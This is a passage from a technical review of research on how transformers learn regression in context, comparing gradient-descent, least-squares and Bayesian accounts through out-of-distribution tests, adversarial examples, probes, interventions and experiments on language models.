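- **Noisy outputs.** The network's error rose near 20 examples, as it does for least squares, which then has just enough weights to fit the noise exactly. Ridge regression with the right penalty avoids most of this rise. But a Bayesian whose training contained no noise would also use least squares here, so this mistake fits both accounts.

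### How much a failed scaling check shows

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, ran the scaling check on a simpler problem. A 12-layer transformer learned to fit polynomials, including straight lines $a + bx$, with the coefficients and inputs all drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. They then widened the range of the coefficients and left the inputs alone. For straight lines, the results were:

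| Coefficients between | Mean squared error | Share of the error from always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 and 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 and 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 and 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

Least squares makes no error on any of these problems. In a direct test, Naim and colleagues scaled up only the outputs, and the transformer's predictions grew much more slowly than the outputs.

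One cause is the layer normalization just before the final read-out. It limits the size of the last token's representation, so the prediction can't exceed a fixed bound, whatever the context. Any transformer of this design must therefore fail the scaling check eventually, even if its earlier layers compute least squares perfectly. But the final normalization isn't the main problem, because a network trained without it had an even larger error in the last row (35.98).

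The paper proposes a second cause, that attention narrows to a few tokens. When queries came from a range nine times wider than in training, first-layer attention was about as concentrated as an even spread over 1.8 tokens. But flattening the attention didn't restore accuracy, either in the trained network or in networks trained with flattened attention from the start. Narrow attention may contribute to the failure, but the experiments don't show that it is the cause.

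The researchers also tried dividing each prompt's outputs by their own scale and then multiplying the prediction by that scale, but they report that the failure pattern remained. This is puzzling for larger coefficients, because after the division the prompts have the same distribution whatever the coefficient range. The remaining failure presumably comes from shifted inputs.

These results refute the claim that the networks run an exact regression algorithm that works at any scale, but the networks could still be running an approximate one. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for gradient descent, for example, multiplies numbers with a GELU, which works only when the numbers are small. A network that used this construction would be running gradient descent but would still break down on large outputs.

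But if an approximate algorithm may fail anywhere outside the training range, this reply makes the account compatible with every result unless its proponents can independently predict how the algorithm will fail. Architecture also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues found that their transformer failed on larger targets too, but an alternative they built from repeatedly applied gated convolutions had 10,000 times less error on unfamiliar targets.

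### A new input covariance

A single layer of linear attention can't adapt to a new covariance, because its matrix $B$ is fixed. Zhang and colleagues show that if all inputs grow by a factor $c$ and the contexts are long, the layer predicts $c^2$ times the right answer.

For shorter contexts, the earlier error formula extends easily. Suppose the input variance changes from 1 to $v$ after training. As a share of the error from always predicting zero, the layer's error is then

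$$1 - 2\eta v + \eta v^2, \qquad \eta = \frac{n}{n+d+1}.$$

Doubling the variance to $v = 2$ makes the layer's error equal to that of always predicting zero, for any $n$ and $d$. With 20 examples in five dimensions, the layer's error rises from 0.23 times that baseline at $v = 1$ to about 7 times at $v = 4$.

Even after training on many covariances, such a layer can make large errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the variance along each direction is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, with a new draw for every sequence. With long contexts, the trained layer multiplies the component of $w$ along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/3$. This factor is correct only when $\lambda = 3$, and on average the layer predicts a third of the correct answer.

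Deeper networks handle changes in input covariance better. The same researchers trained GPT-2-style networks on 20-dimensional problems, some networks with a fixed covariance and others with random ones. Those trained on the fixed covariance handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Those trained on random covariances did better on the larger inputs, but they still performed worse than least squares at nine times the variance. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that varying the input variances during training makes networks more robust to new ones.

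Training on varied input covariances helps, which is evidence against exact Bayesian inference outside the training range. The input distribution cancels in Bayes' rule, so the Bayes-optimal predictor is the same function whether the covariances are fixed or varied. Two networks that had completely learned this function would behave alike on every input. The two kinds of training differ in which inputs they force the network to predict accurately.

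*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) tests shifts in the regression weights and in the inputs separately, comparing a transformer trained on a mixture of regression problems with the exact posterior mean. The two behaved similarly when the weights were scaled or shifted, so the transformer's predictions on unusual tasks were roughly those of a Bayesian with its training prior. Scaling the inputs affected the transformer more than the posterior mean. The transformer could handle a factor of two to some extent, but not three.

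Even correct examples can make predictions worse if their inputs are unfamiliar to the model. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) used functions of a single input between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Adding ten correctly labelled examples from outside this range to a context of 20 ordinary ones made predictions inside the range much worse, whether the extra examples came first or last. A Bayesian predictor would, on average, do better with more correct data, or at least no worse.

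### Weight vectors from part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* keeps the inputs Gaussian and restricts the tasks instead. Each task is a ten-dimensional unit weight vector within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. These vectors form a spherical cap, which covers the whole sphere at $\phi = 180°$. The researchers trained twelve ten-layer networks for caps from 15° to 180°, drawing a new task from the cap for every sequence. They tested each network with 50-example contexts on tasks from all over the sphere.

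Without noise, networks trained on tasks from a cap narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside that cap. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well on all tasks, including those pointing almost directly away from the centre of the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition occurred at about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap could not do this. Its estimate is an average of vectors in the cap, and after many noisy examples it approaches the vector that fits best. If the cap extends to 120° and the task lies at 175°, the closest vector is 55° away, and the expected squared error is about 0.85, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The networks above the transition have therefore departed from their training prior. They saw new tasks throughout training, so a finite list of tasks can't be the reason.

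Below the transition, the networks used their prior. With few examples, they had a lower error than least squares on tasks inside the cap. But they only partly matched Bayesian behaviour. From about 45° upwards, networks did better on distant tasks than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their cap. The network trained on the narrowest cap also did worse than least squares on its own tasks once contexts were long, when a Bayesian predictor would have done at least as well.

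The generalization is less dramatic than the angles make it seem, because most of a sphere's surface in ten dimensions lies near its equator, and a 120° cap covers 94% of it. The average weight vector in this cap has a length of only 0.04, and the tasks vary by similar amounts in every direction. A network that used only the mean and covariance of its tasks would therefore behave almost like one trained on the whole sphere. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, and the transition still came at about 120°. Reducing the number of layers from ten to two or three didn't move the transition either.

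Generalization also depends on the number of training tasks. The researchers trained 480 more networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different widths. With short lists, networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With long lists, they generalized within the cap if it was narrow and to the whole sphere if it was wide. Generalization also requires varied inputs. When the tasks covered the sphere but the inputs came from a cap, a less regular transition appeared at about 105°.

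Even a narrow cap contains some variation in every direction. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) left some directions out of training altogether, then tested transformers on weight vectors orthogonal to all those in training. The transformers failed where least squares would have succeeded. Bayesian inference with the training prior would also have failed, because a prior that rules out a direction keeps the estimate at zero in that direction whatever the examples show. The result therefore counts against least squares but not against Bayesian inference with the training prior.

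### Examples chosen to mislead

Random shifts may miss the contexts on which two methods differ most. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) searched for such contexts deliberately in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They altered a few examples so that one predictor gave a chosen wrong answer, then tested another predictor on the same context. If both use the same algorithm, the second should give the same wrong answer.

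For example, given the earlier context of $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and a query of 3, the single linear layer predicts 3.0. Changing the second output from 3 to 12.33 raises its prediction to the target of 10. With the same change, least squares predicts 16, which is also far from its original prediction but misses the target.

Anwar and colleagues proved that changing one example can make a trained linear layer predict any number. Their experiments used noiseless, 20-dimensional problems with 40 examples, and the target was the answer given by a weight vector orthogonal to the true one. Contexts designed for one gradient step moved the predictions of trained linear layers almost exactly to the target. The same contexts disrupted the predictions of GPT-2-style networks of every depth tested, but didn't move them to the target. These networks therefore don't take a single gradient step, but this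 is weak evidence against the gradient descent account, in which deeper networks take more steps.

The transformers tested shared some weaknesses with least squares and also had their own. When researchers altered three inputs to mislead least squares, some transformers gave similar wrong answers and others didn't. Inputs altered to mislead a transformer produced much larger disagreements between it and least squares. Disagreement grew as the target answer moved further from the correct one.

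Misleading contexts transferred well between networks that differed only in their random seed when the networks had three or six layers, but transfer got progressively worse in deeper networks. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers trained in the same way may learn different algorithms, though they acknowledge that the networks might instead implement one algorithm with different parameters.

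Approximation errors are another possible explanation. The search for a misleading context follows the network's gradient, so it finds that network's errors, and two approximations of the same method can have different errors. The study also didn't test contexts designed for several gradient steps, GD++ or Newton's method, which are better candidates for deep networks.

After 100,000 extra training steps on contexts with misleading examples, the networks became much harder to mislead. Training on contexts with three altered examples also protected them against contexts with seven. Least squares has no such protection, because an extreme enough output in any example that influences the prediction can move that prediction arbitrarily far. A Bayesian who expected some examples to be corrupt would discount the suspicious ones, and the networks' behavior became closer to this after the extra training.

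## What the internals show: probes, weights and interventions

Two networks can make the same predictions on every test context but compute them differently. For a single layer of linear attention, the weights show how the prediction is computed. The weights of deeper networks are much harder to interpret, and a read-out from every layer shows only how the prediction develops. Researchers therefore look for the intermediate quantities that a candidate procedure would compute and note the order in which they appear. They can then change one of these quantities and check whether the output changes as the procedure implies. Several studies have looked for such quantities in regression networks, but very few have tried to change them.

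### What probes can read

Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on four-dimensional regression, froze it, and trained probes on its activations. A probe is a small model trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal state. They probed for the product of inputs and targets, $X^\top y$, and for the least-squares weights.

Each probe takes a weighted average of one layer's activations, with weights that depend only on position, and passes the result through a linear map or a small feed-forward network. Each combination of layer and number of examples has its own probe. Because the averaging comes first, a probe can't multiply each input by its corresponding output and add up the products. With two or more examples, it can recover $X^\top y$ only if the transformer has already combined the inputs and outputs.

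Probes could read neither $X^\top y$ nor the least-squares weights from the input layer. $X^\top y$ became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The probes also relied on plausible tokens. They recovered the value after $n$ examples mainly from the token for $y_n$. Once four examples had determined the weights, they drew about evenly on the later output tokens.

As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on tasks where every regression weight was 1, so it could add up the entries of the query and ignore the examples. When this network received ordinary regression data, probes recovered the quantities much less accurately. The probes' success on the first network therefore reflects something that network had learned to compute, not just the presence of the examples in its input.

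Feed-forward probes did better than linear ones, so the network stores these quantities in a nonlinear form, whereas both of Akyürek and colleagues' constructions store them linearly. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the tokens never contain the weight vector, and this kind of probe could not reassemble it. The trained network seems to hold the weight vector, but not in the form that any of these constructions suggests.

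### Why the order fits every account

Gradient descent from zero begins with a multiple of $X^\top y$ and reaches the least-squares weights only after many steps. Ridge regression and Newton's method both multiply $X^\top y$ by an inverse or an approximate inverse, which takes longer to compute than $X^\top y$ itself. All three would naturally produce $X^\top y$ before the weights, so this order doesn't distinguish between them. It does count against the version of GD++ in the convergence proof, which uses the outputs $y$ only in its last layer.

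The two quantities are also closely related. By the earlier formula for the best single gradient step, when the data are noiseless, the right multiple of $X^\top y$ estimates the weights with $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the error of always guessing zero. With four dimensions and 40 examples, this is 11%. A probe given only $X^\top y$ could therefore account for 89% of the variation in the weights, and the remaining 11% requires correcting for $X^\top X$.

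Researchers would learn more by probing for quantities that only one method needs, such as the products $A_k x_i$ in Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's method.

### Readable but unused

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, give a simple example of how a network could do without the weight altogether. Take one noiseless example $(x_1, y_1)$ and a query $x_2$. The network can compute

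$$\frac{y_1}{x_1}\,x_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad y_1\,\frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

The answers are the same, but only the first calculation produces the weight $w = y_1/x_1$ along the way.

Conversely, a quantity can be readable only because it is related to one that the network uses. In the same paper, researchers trained transformers to predict the motion of an undamped oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, and probed them for quantities from three numerical methods, all of which were readable. They then made artificial activations containing only the quantities from one method, the matrix exponential. Probes for the other two methods scored nearly as well on these as on the real networks. Probes for $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights could mislead in the same way in regression.

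*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) studies models in which one transformer compresses all the examples into a short vector, and a second network predicts from only this vector and the query. In linear regression, a linear probe could read the true weights from the vector, but the predictions got much worse when the queries came from a distribution three times as wide as in training. Replacing the second network with an exact inner product greatly improved these predictions. The vector was the second network's only source of information about the task, so the network did use it, but it hadn't learned to multiply the weights by the query in general.

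### The intervention that would test use

Suppose a probe finds an estimate $\hat w$ at some layer. The direct test is to replace it with another vector $w'$ and let the rest of the network run. If the remaining layers only multiply the estimate by the query, the prediction has to change by

$$(w' - \hat w)^\top x$$

for every query $x$. If $\hat w = (1, 0)$ becomes $w' = (1, 2)$, the prediction for the query $(3, 1)$ should rise from 3 to 5, while the prediction for $(3, 0)$ should stay at 3.

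Changing the estimate $\hat w$ in an earlier layer would also help to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient descent would partly undo the change, because every later step pulls the estimate back towards the least-squares solution. With $r$ steps left, a change $\delta$ shrinks to $(I - \eta S)^r\,\delta$. For a step size of 0.1 and five remaining steps, 59% of the change survives along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue 1, and none survives where the eigenvalue is 10. Newton's method carries the matrix $A_k$ from one iteration to the next, not $\hat w$, so replacing an intermediate $\hat w$ would have no effect.

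A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such experiments can mislead because the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, the experimenter may have changed a correlated quantity as well, or several circuits may do the same job. If the network keeps two copies of the weights, changing only one may have no effect even though the network uses both.

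### Interventions on regression networks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran this test on $y = wx$, with a single weight and no noise. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32. Each had one attention head and no layer normalization, which makes the networks easier to analyse. The larger networks usually encoded $w$ linearly, a few encoded something closer to $w^2$, and many small ones didn't encode it at all.

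To change the weight, the researchers trained a "reverse probe" that predicts a network's activations from $w$ and $w^2$. They replaced the activations with the reverse probe's output for $w = 0.5$, then divided each prediction by its query to get the implied weight.

| Result of setting the weight to 0.5 | Networks |
|---|---|
| Success | 4 |
| Partial success, linear encoding | 3 |
| Partial success, quadratic encoding | 2 |
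| Failure | 16 |

In the networks with a quadratic encoding, the implied weights clustered around both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the activations mainly recorded the square of the weight. This detail is convincing because it links an error in the output to the form of the encoding.

The four successes are good evidence that some transformers compute a weight and then use it. The 16 failures don't show that the others work differently, since the reverse probe may have produced poor activations or missed another copy of the weight. The test also can't distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method or an exact solution (a single division when there is one weight and no noise), because it doesn't reveal how a network computed the weight it stores.

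*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) studies transient generalization by changing the weights of three-layer regression transformers. Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to small weight changes in each direction. Projecting the second layer's feed-forward weights onto the most sensitive directions made the networks better on new tasks and worse on memorized ones. The projections closed about half the gap to the best performance earlier in training. The memorized tasks therefore seem to be stored partly in separate directions, so a network that has come to resemble dMMSE may still contain much of its earlier, generalizing solution.

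In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, decoders trained on one memorizing network for Markov chains suggest that its internal summary of the task encodes the posterior over training chains, not the transition statistics of the sequence. A comparable test for dMMSE would check whether the probabilities $p_i$ of the listed regression tasks can be decoded from the network.

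Other work extracts "task vectors", activations that summarize the task and can replace the examples when researchers insert them into another prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they can emerge in transformers trained from scratch on linear regression, given a suitable input format and enough capacity, but remain noisy. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimates task vectors for regression by averaging late-context activations over many sequences from the same task. Averaging removes noise, but also any differences in how the network represents the same task in different contexts.

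### TabPFN

Two studies from 2026 examine the internals of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) probed version 2 for the two coefficients of a linear function. When each pair of coefficients had its own dataset, the probes failed even on their training data. When the researchers combined the datasets into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, the probes worked well from about layer 6. The researchers suspect that these probes identified the original dataset rather than decoding the coefficients. They excluded the extra column's activations from the probe, but attention could have copied its information into the activations they did use.

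In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) intervened on TabPFN 2.5 using two nonlinear problems. One method was activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Copying all the activations at any layer restored about 100% of the original prediction. The researchers take this as a sign that the representation is highly distributed, but any such network would give the same result, because the remaining layers receive the same input as in the original run.

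Disabling single attention heads was more informative. The largest effect was 0.076 standard deviations on the first problem, in the first layer, and 0.074 on the second, in one of the last layers. The same head was responsible both times. But these heads move information between the columns of a single row, and learning from examples requires comparing rows, so the experiment provides little evidence about which regression algorithm TabPFN might use.

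### A test of a Bayesian mechanism

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran a more complete test on a discrete problem in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained networks on groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is positive or negative with equal probability. The other two, the children, each copy its value with probability $p$. The three appear in random order, so the network often has to infer the parent from its children.

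If $p = 0.8$, one positive child makes the odds of a positive parent 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. One positive and one negative child leave the odds even. Each child thus shifts the log-odds by the same amount, $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, up if the child is positive and down if it is negative.

The researchers trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Every network saw three contexts, each with its own symbols and value of $p$ (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). In one context, the networks were never trained to predict the parent after both children had appeared. They still made reasonable predictions in that case, though less accurate ones than elsewhere.

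Patching showed that only one of the two attention layers mattered. That layer roughly averages the symbols seen so far, which produces a "belief coordinate" that is positive, negative or, when the children disagree, zero. Two positive children give the same average as one, so this coordinate encodes the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

The strength comes from the final layer normalization. Each symbol's activations also encode which of the three variables it is, and these parts partly cancel when the network averages two symbols, which shrinks the activations. Layer normalization divides by their spread, so the belief coordinate comes out larger after two children than after one. This mechanism also explains the networks' main error. In the context with missing training data, the shrinkage was only 67% of what it was elsewhere, so the predicted log odds fell short of $2\lambda$.

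Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the belief coordinate directly after one child had appeared. A Bayesian who becomes more confident about the parent must also revise the prediction for the other child, by a specific amount:

$$2P(\text{child}) - 1 = (2p - 1)\,\big(2P(\text{parent}) - 1\big)$$

With $p = 0.8$, raising the probability that the parent is positive from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise the probability that the child is positive from 0.68 to 0.76. The networks' two predictions closely followed this linear relationship, most accurately for $p = 0.9$. A direction that merely favoured the parent's symbol would not be expected to change the child's prediction by the right amount. This result is much better evidence for a Bayesian mechanism than a probe or an intervention that checks a single output.

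Only part of this mechanism could carry over to regression. Regression also adds up evidence from separate examples, in $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. Softmax attention computes averages, so a regression network also needs the number of examples, because the prior should count for less as the context grows. But the discrete task has only one binary unknown and no step that corresponds to inverting a matrix, so the result doesn't favour gradient descent, Newton's method or an exact solution.

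The testing method carries over better. In Panwar and colleagues' mixture, $\beta_+$ is the probability that the first weight is $+3$, and it sets the relative weight of the estimates $\hat w_+$ and $\hat w_-$. If a network represents $\beta_+$ and an experimenter raises it by 0.2, the prediction for every query $x$ should change by $0.2\,(\hat w_+ - \hat w_-)^\top x$. None of the intervention studies described here has tried this on a regression transformer.

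## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Language models train on ordinary text, so researchers don't know the models' task prior or the best possible answer to a prompt. They can only compare how a model learns from examples with how another method does, or check whether the model's predictions have properties that any Bayesian learner's predictions would have.

The training loss is different too. A language model writes a number as a string of tokens and learns to give the right token a high probability. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a paper on tropical cyclones, notes that this loss doesn't directly encode numerical distance. If the next token is 4, the loss penalizes probability on 5 as much as probability on 9. A perfect model would still match the posterior predictive, but an imperfect one may make errors that squared error would have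 discouraged.

The constructions prove only that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent on its examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that training on ordinary text need not produce such weights.

### In-context learning as fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that pretrained language models do learn in context by gradient descent. Their starting point is an identity. Fine-tuning a linear layer by gradient descent adds a sum to its weights, with one term for each example. If $x_i$ is an example's input and $e_i$ its error signal, the effect on a new input $x$ is

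$$\Delta W x = \Big(\sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) x = \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The right-hand side is linear attention, with the error signals as values and the inputs as keys. Attention to the examples in a prompt therefore acts like a temporary change of weights.

This identity holds for every linear attention layer, whatever its weights. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" by analogy, but the identity doesn't imply that the values are the gradient of any loss. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are prediction errors only because the weight matrices were chosen to make them so. The argument about language models therefore depends on the experiments.

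Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They compared giving a model up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. Fine-tuning took one step per example, in the order they appeared in the prompt, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

In-context learning correctly answered 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. This overlap is less impressive given how many errors in-context learning corrected overall. On one sentiment dataset, adding examples raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, so in-context learning must have corrected at least 75% of the original errors, however it worked. The overlap on that dataset was 92%. A better test would also have measured how often in-context learning corrected errors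 that fine-tuning did not.

The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes.

### Untrained networks score as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that output is $z$, and the two methods add random vectors $r$ and $r'$, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with three times its squared length. The changes have nothing in common. After rescaling, however, they become

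$$\frac{r - z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\|z\|},$$

which share the term $-z$ and have a cosine similarity of 0.25. That is higher than either average in the original paper. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, removing the rescaling lowered the average from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then ran the comparison on a network with random weights, which can't learn in context at all. Its similarity averaged about 0.09 over five datasets, the same as the trained model's. For changes in the attention weights, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15, so the paper's summary that untrained networks do at least as well is true only of the outputs.

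Another reason to doubt that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning is that a layer in a forward pass receives information only from earlier layers, whereas its update in fine-tuning depends on gradients from later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. This raised the similarity of the outputs to 0.17, which is still low, and they suspect that the variant's larger updates explain part of the gain.

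These results do not apply to the regression constructions, which use "gradient descent" in a different sense. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model's own weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' account, the forward pass uses gradient descent to fit a small linear model to the examples.

### Order and outputs

Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. Reordering eight examples in the prompt changed its predictions, but order makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that order matters if one trains on the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had tried stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common variant, and found both much less sensitive to order than in-context learning. Sensitivity to order doesn't favour a rival account, though, because order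 makes no difference in those accounts either.

They also make a weaker argument, based on sparsity. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. But rotating the keys and queries together fills in the zeros without changing any attention score.

Shen and colleagues' direct comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning is more convincing. They fine-tuned LLaMA on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The two sets overlapped less with each other than the in-context sets did when the examples were given in two different orders. On a news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. In-context learning could match the 69% with far fewer examples.

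This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the model. Shen and colleagues also looked for a smaller hidden model by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search everywhere one might be. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

### A test that needs no prior

On the Bayesian side, Xie and colleagues' theory treats a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept but doesn't give the prior of a real language model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that holds for every prior, provided the order of the data carries no information. After $n$ observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

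$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Under the martingale property, if a model generates further data from its own predictions, those predictions may change in any single run, but their average over many runs should stay the same, because the generated data adds no new information.

For the earlier coin with a uniform prior, two heads and one tail give a 3/5 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The average is $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac46 + \tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36 = \tfrac35$, which equals the current prediction. A predictor that rose to 0.8 after a head and fell to 0.5 after a tail would average 0.68, so its predictions would drift towards heads.

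Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. When given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 more, they fell outside that range more often. With draws from a Gaussian, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on invented patient records written in words.

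These results count against Bayesian inference that assumes interchangeable data, in models that are now several years old. The paper's claim that they falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian is too strong. The long runs are weak evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges, because a model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. More importantly, a Bayesian who thinks that order might matter can also fail the test. Order usually does matter in ordinary text, so a model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly might not treat a list of flips as interchangeable.

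Later work adapts the martingale test. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to reasoning, where a model's initial belief should not predict which way the belief will change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over a model's own sequence of answers and drops the assumption that order is irrelevant. *BayesBench* (2026) presents coin flips to the model over several turns of a conversation.

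### Coin flips and forgetting

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models, mostly from 2024, with an explicit updating rule. Every model began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction tuning responded little to being told how biased the coin was, but they did respond to being shown flips. In one family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at using the flips.

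The rule keeps a weight $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails and predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each flip, it multiplies both weights by a factor $\gamma$ and adds 1 to the side that came up. With $\gamma = 1$ this is exact Bayesian updating, and with a smaller $\gamma$ older flips gradually count for less. The best-fitting $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model.

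Gupta and colleagues blame poor priors more than faulty updates, but these factors imply a very short memory. The total weight of past flips can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which ranges from 1.4 to 11 flips. For a coin with a fixed bias, that is a serious departure from Bayes' rule. But the coin in this experiment changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, so some forgetting was useful.

A forgetful predictor can also pass the martingale test, even though its predictions depend on the order of the data and it never becomes certain of the coin's bias. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights of 6 and 4, the predicted chance of heads is 0.6. A head raises it to 0.64 and a tail lowers it to 0.54, so its expected value after the next flip is still 0.6. Falck and colleagues' separate check, whether uncertainty shrinks with more data as fast as a Bayesian's, could detect such a predictor. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5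 did worse on that check than Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model.

### Averaging over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, ask how much sensitivity to order costs a language model when the data are interchangeable. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Then

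$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J,$$

where $J$ is never negative and measures the cost of using a single order. If the exact chance of heads is 0.6 and a model predicts 0.5 in one order and 0.7 in the other, its average is exactly right. A single order costs 0.031 bits on average, all of it due to order.

After 256 coin flips in a single order, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had divergences of only 0.020 and 0.011 bits. But by then simply counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule. Small samples are more informative, and Chlon and colleagues also tested regression with them. They gave the models plain lists of numbers and compared the predicted next digit with two references. One is the Bayesian posterior predictive, and the other takes the least-squares line as certain and adds only the noise. For the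 smaller model and one input variable, the divergences in bits were:

| Examples | From the Bayesian prediction | From the least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The two reference distributions have nearly the same centre, but the Bayesian one is wider when there are few examples. The model is therefore suitably less certain with less data. This doesn't show that it computes a posterior, because any cautious predictor would look more Bayesian by this measure, and 0.77 bits is a poor match. The model's uncertainty also varied from query to query roughly as a Bayesian's would, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.74, which is somewhat better evidence.

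In the coin task, Chlon and colleagues also copied a small learned part of the smaller model's activations from a prompt with one count of heads into a prompt with another. This moved the prediction more than 85% of the way to the one for the first prompt, while copying random parts of the same size had no such effect. So the model uses the count, as would both a Bayesian and someone who only tracks frequencies.

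### Regression in recent models

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do linear and nonlinear regression from examples in a prompt, about as well as standard supervised methods. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with functions drawn from Gaussian processes, for which the optimal predictions can be calculated. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples. With more examples, the models' errors approached those of the optimal predictions, which are calculated using the functions' true smoothness.

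The models also did much better than copying the output of the nearest example, but this is a weak baseline. The stated variances of the functions and the noise are equal, so copying is never better than always predicting zero.

Akata and colleagues tried to infer the models' prior by finding which kind of function made their predictions most probable. Rough functions did, at least with one input. But rough functions allow a wider range of predictions, and the test classified even an exact method that assumed smooth functions as rough. Correcting for this removed the preference for rough functions in some cases, though a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained. Fine-tuning on smooth functions lowered the error on new smooth functions, so a model's implicit prior can follow its training tasks, as the Bayesian account predicts.

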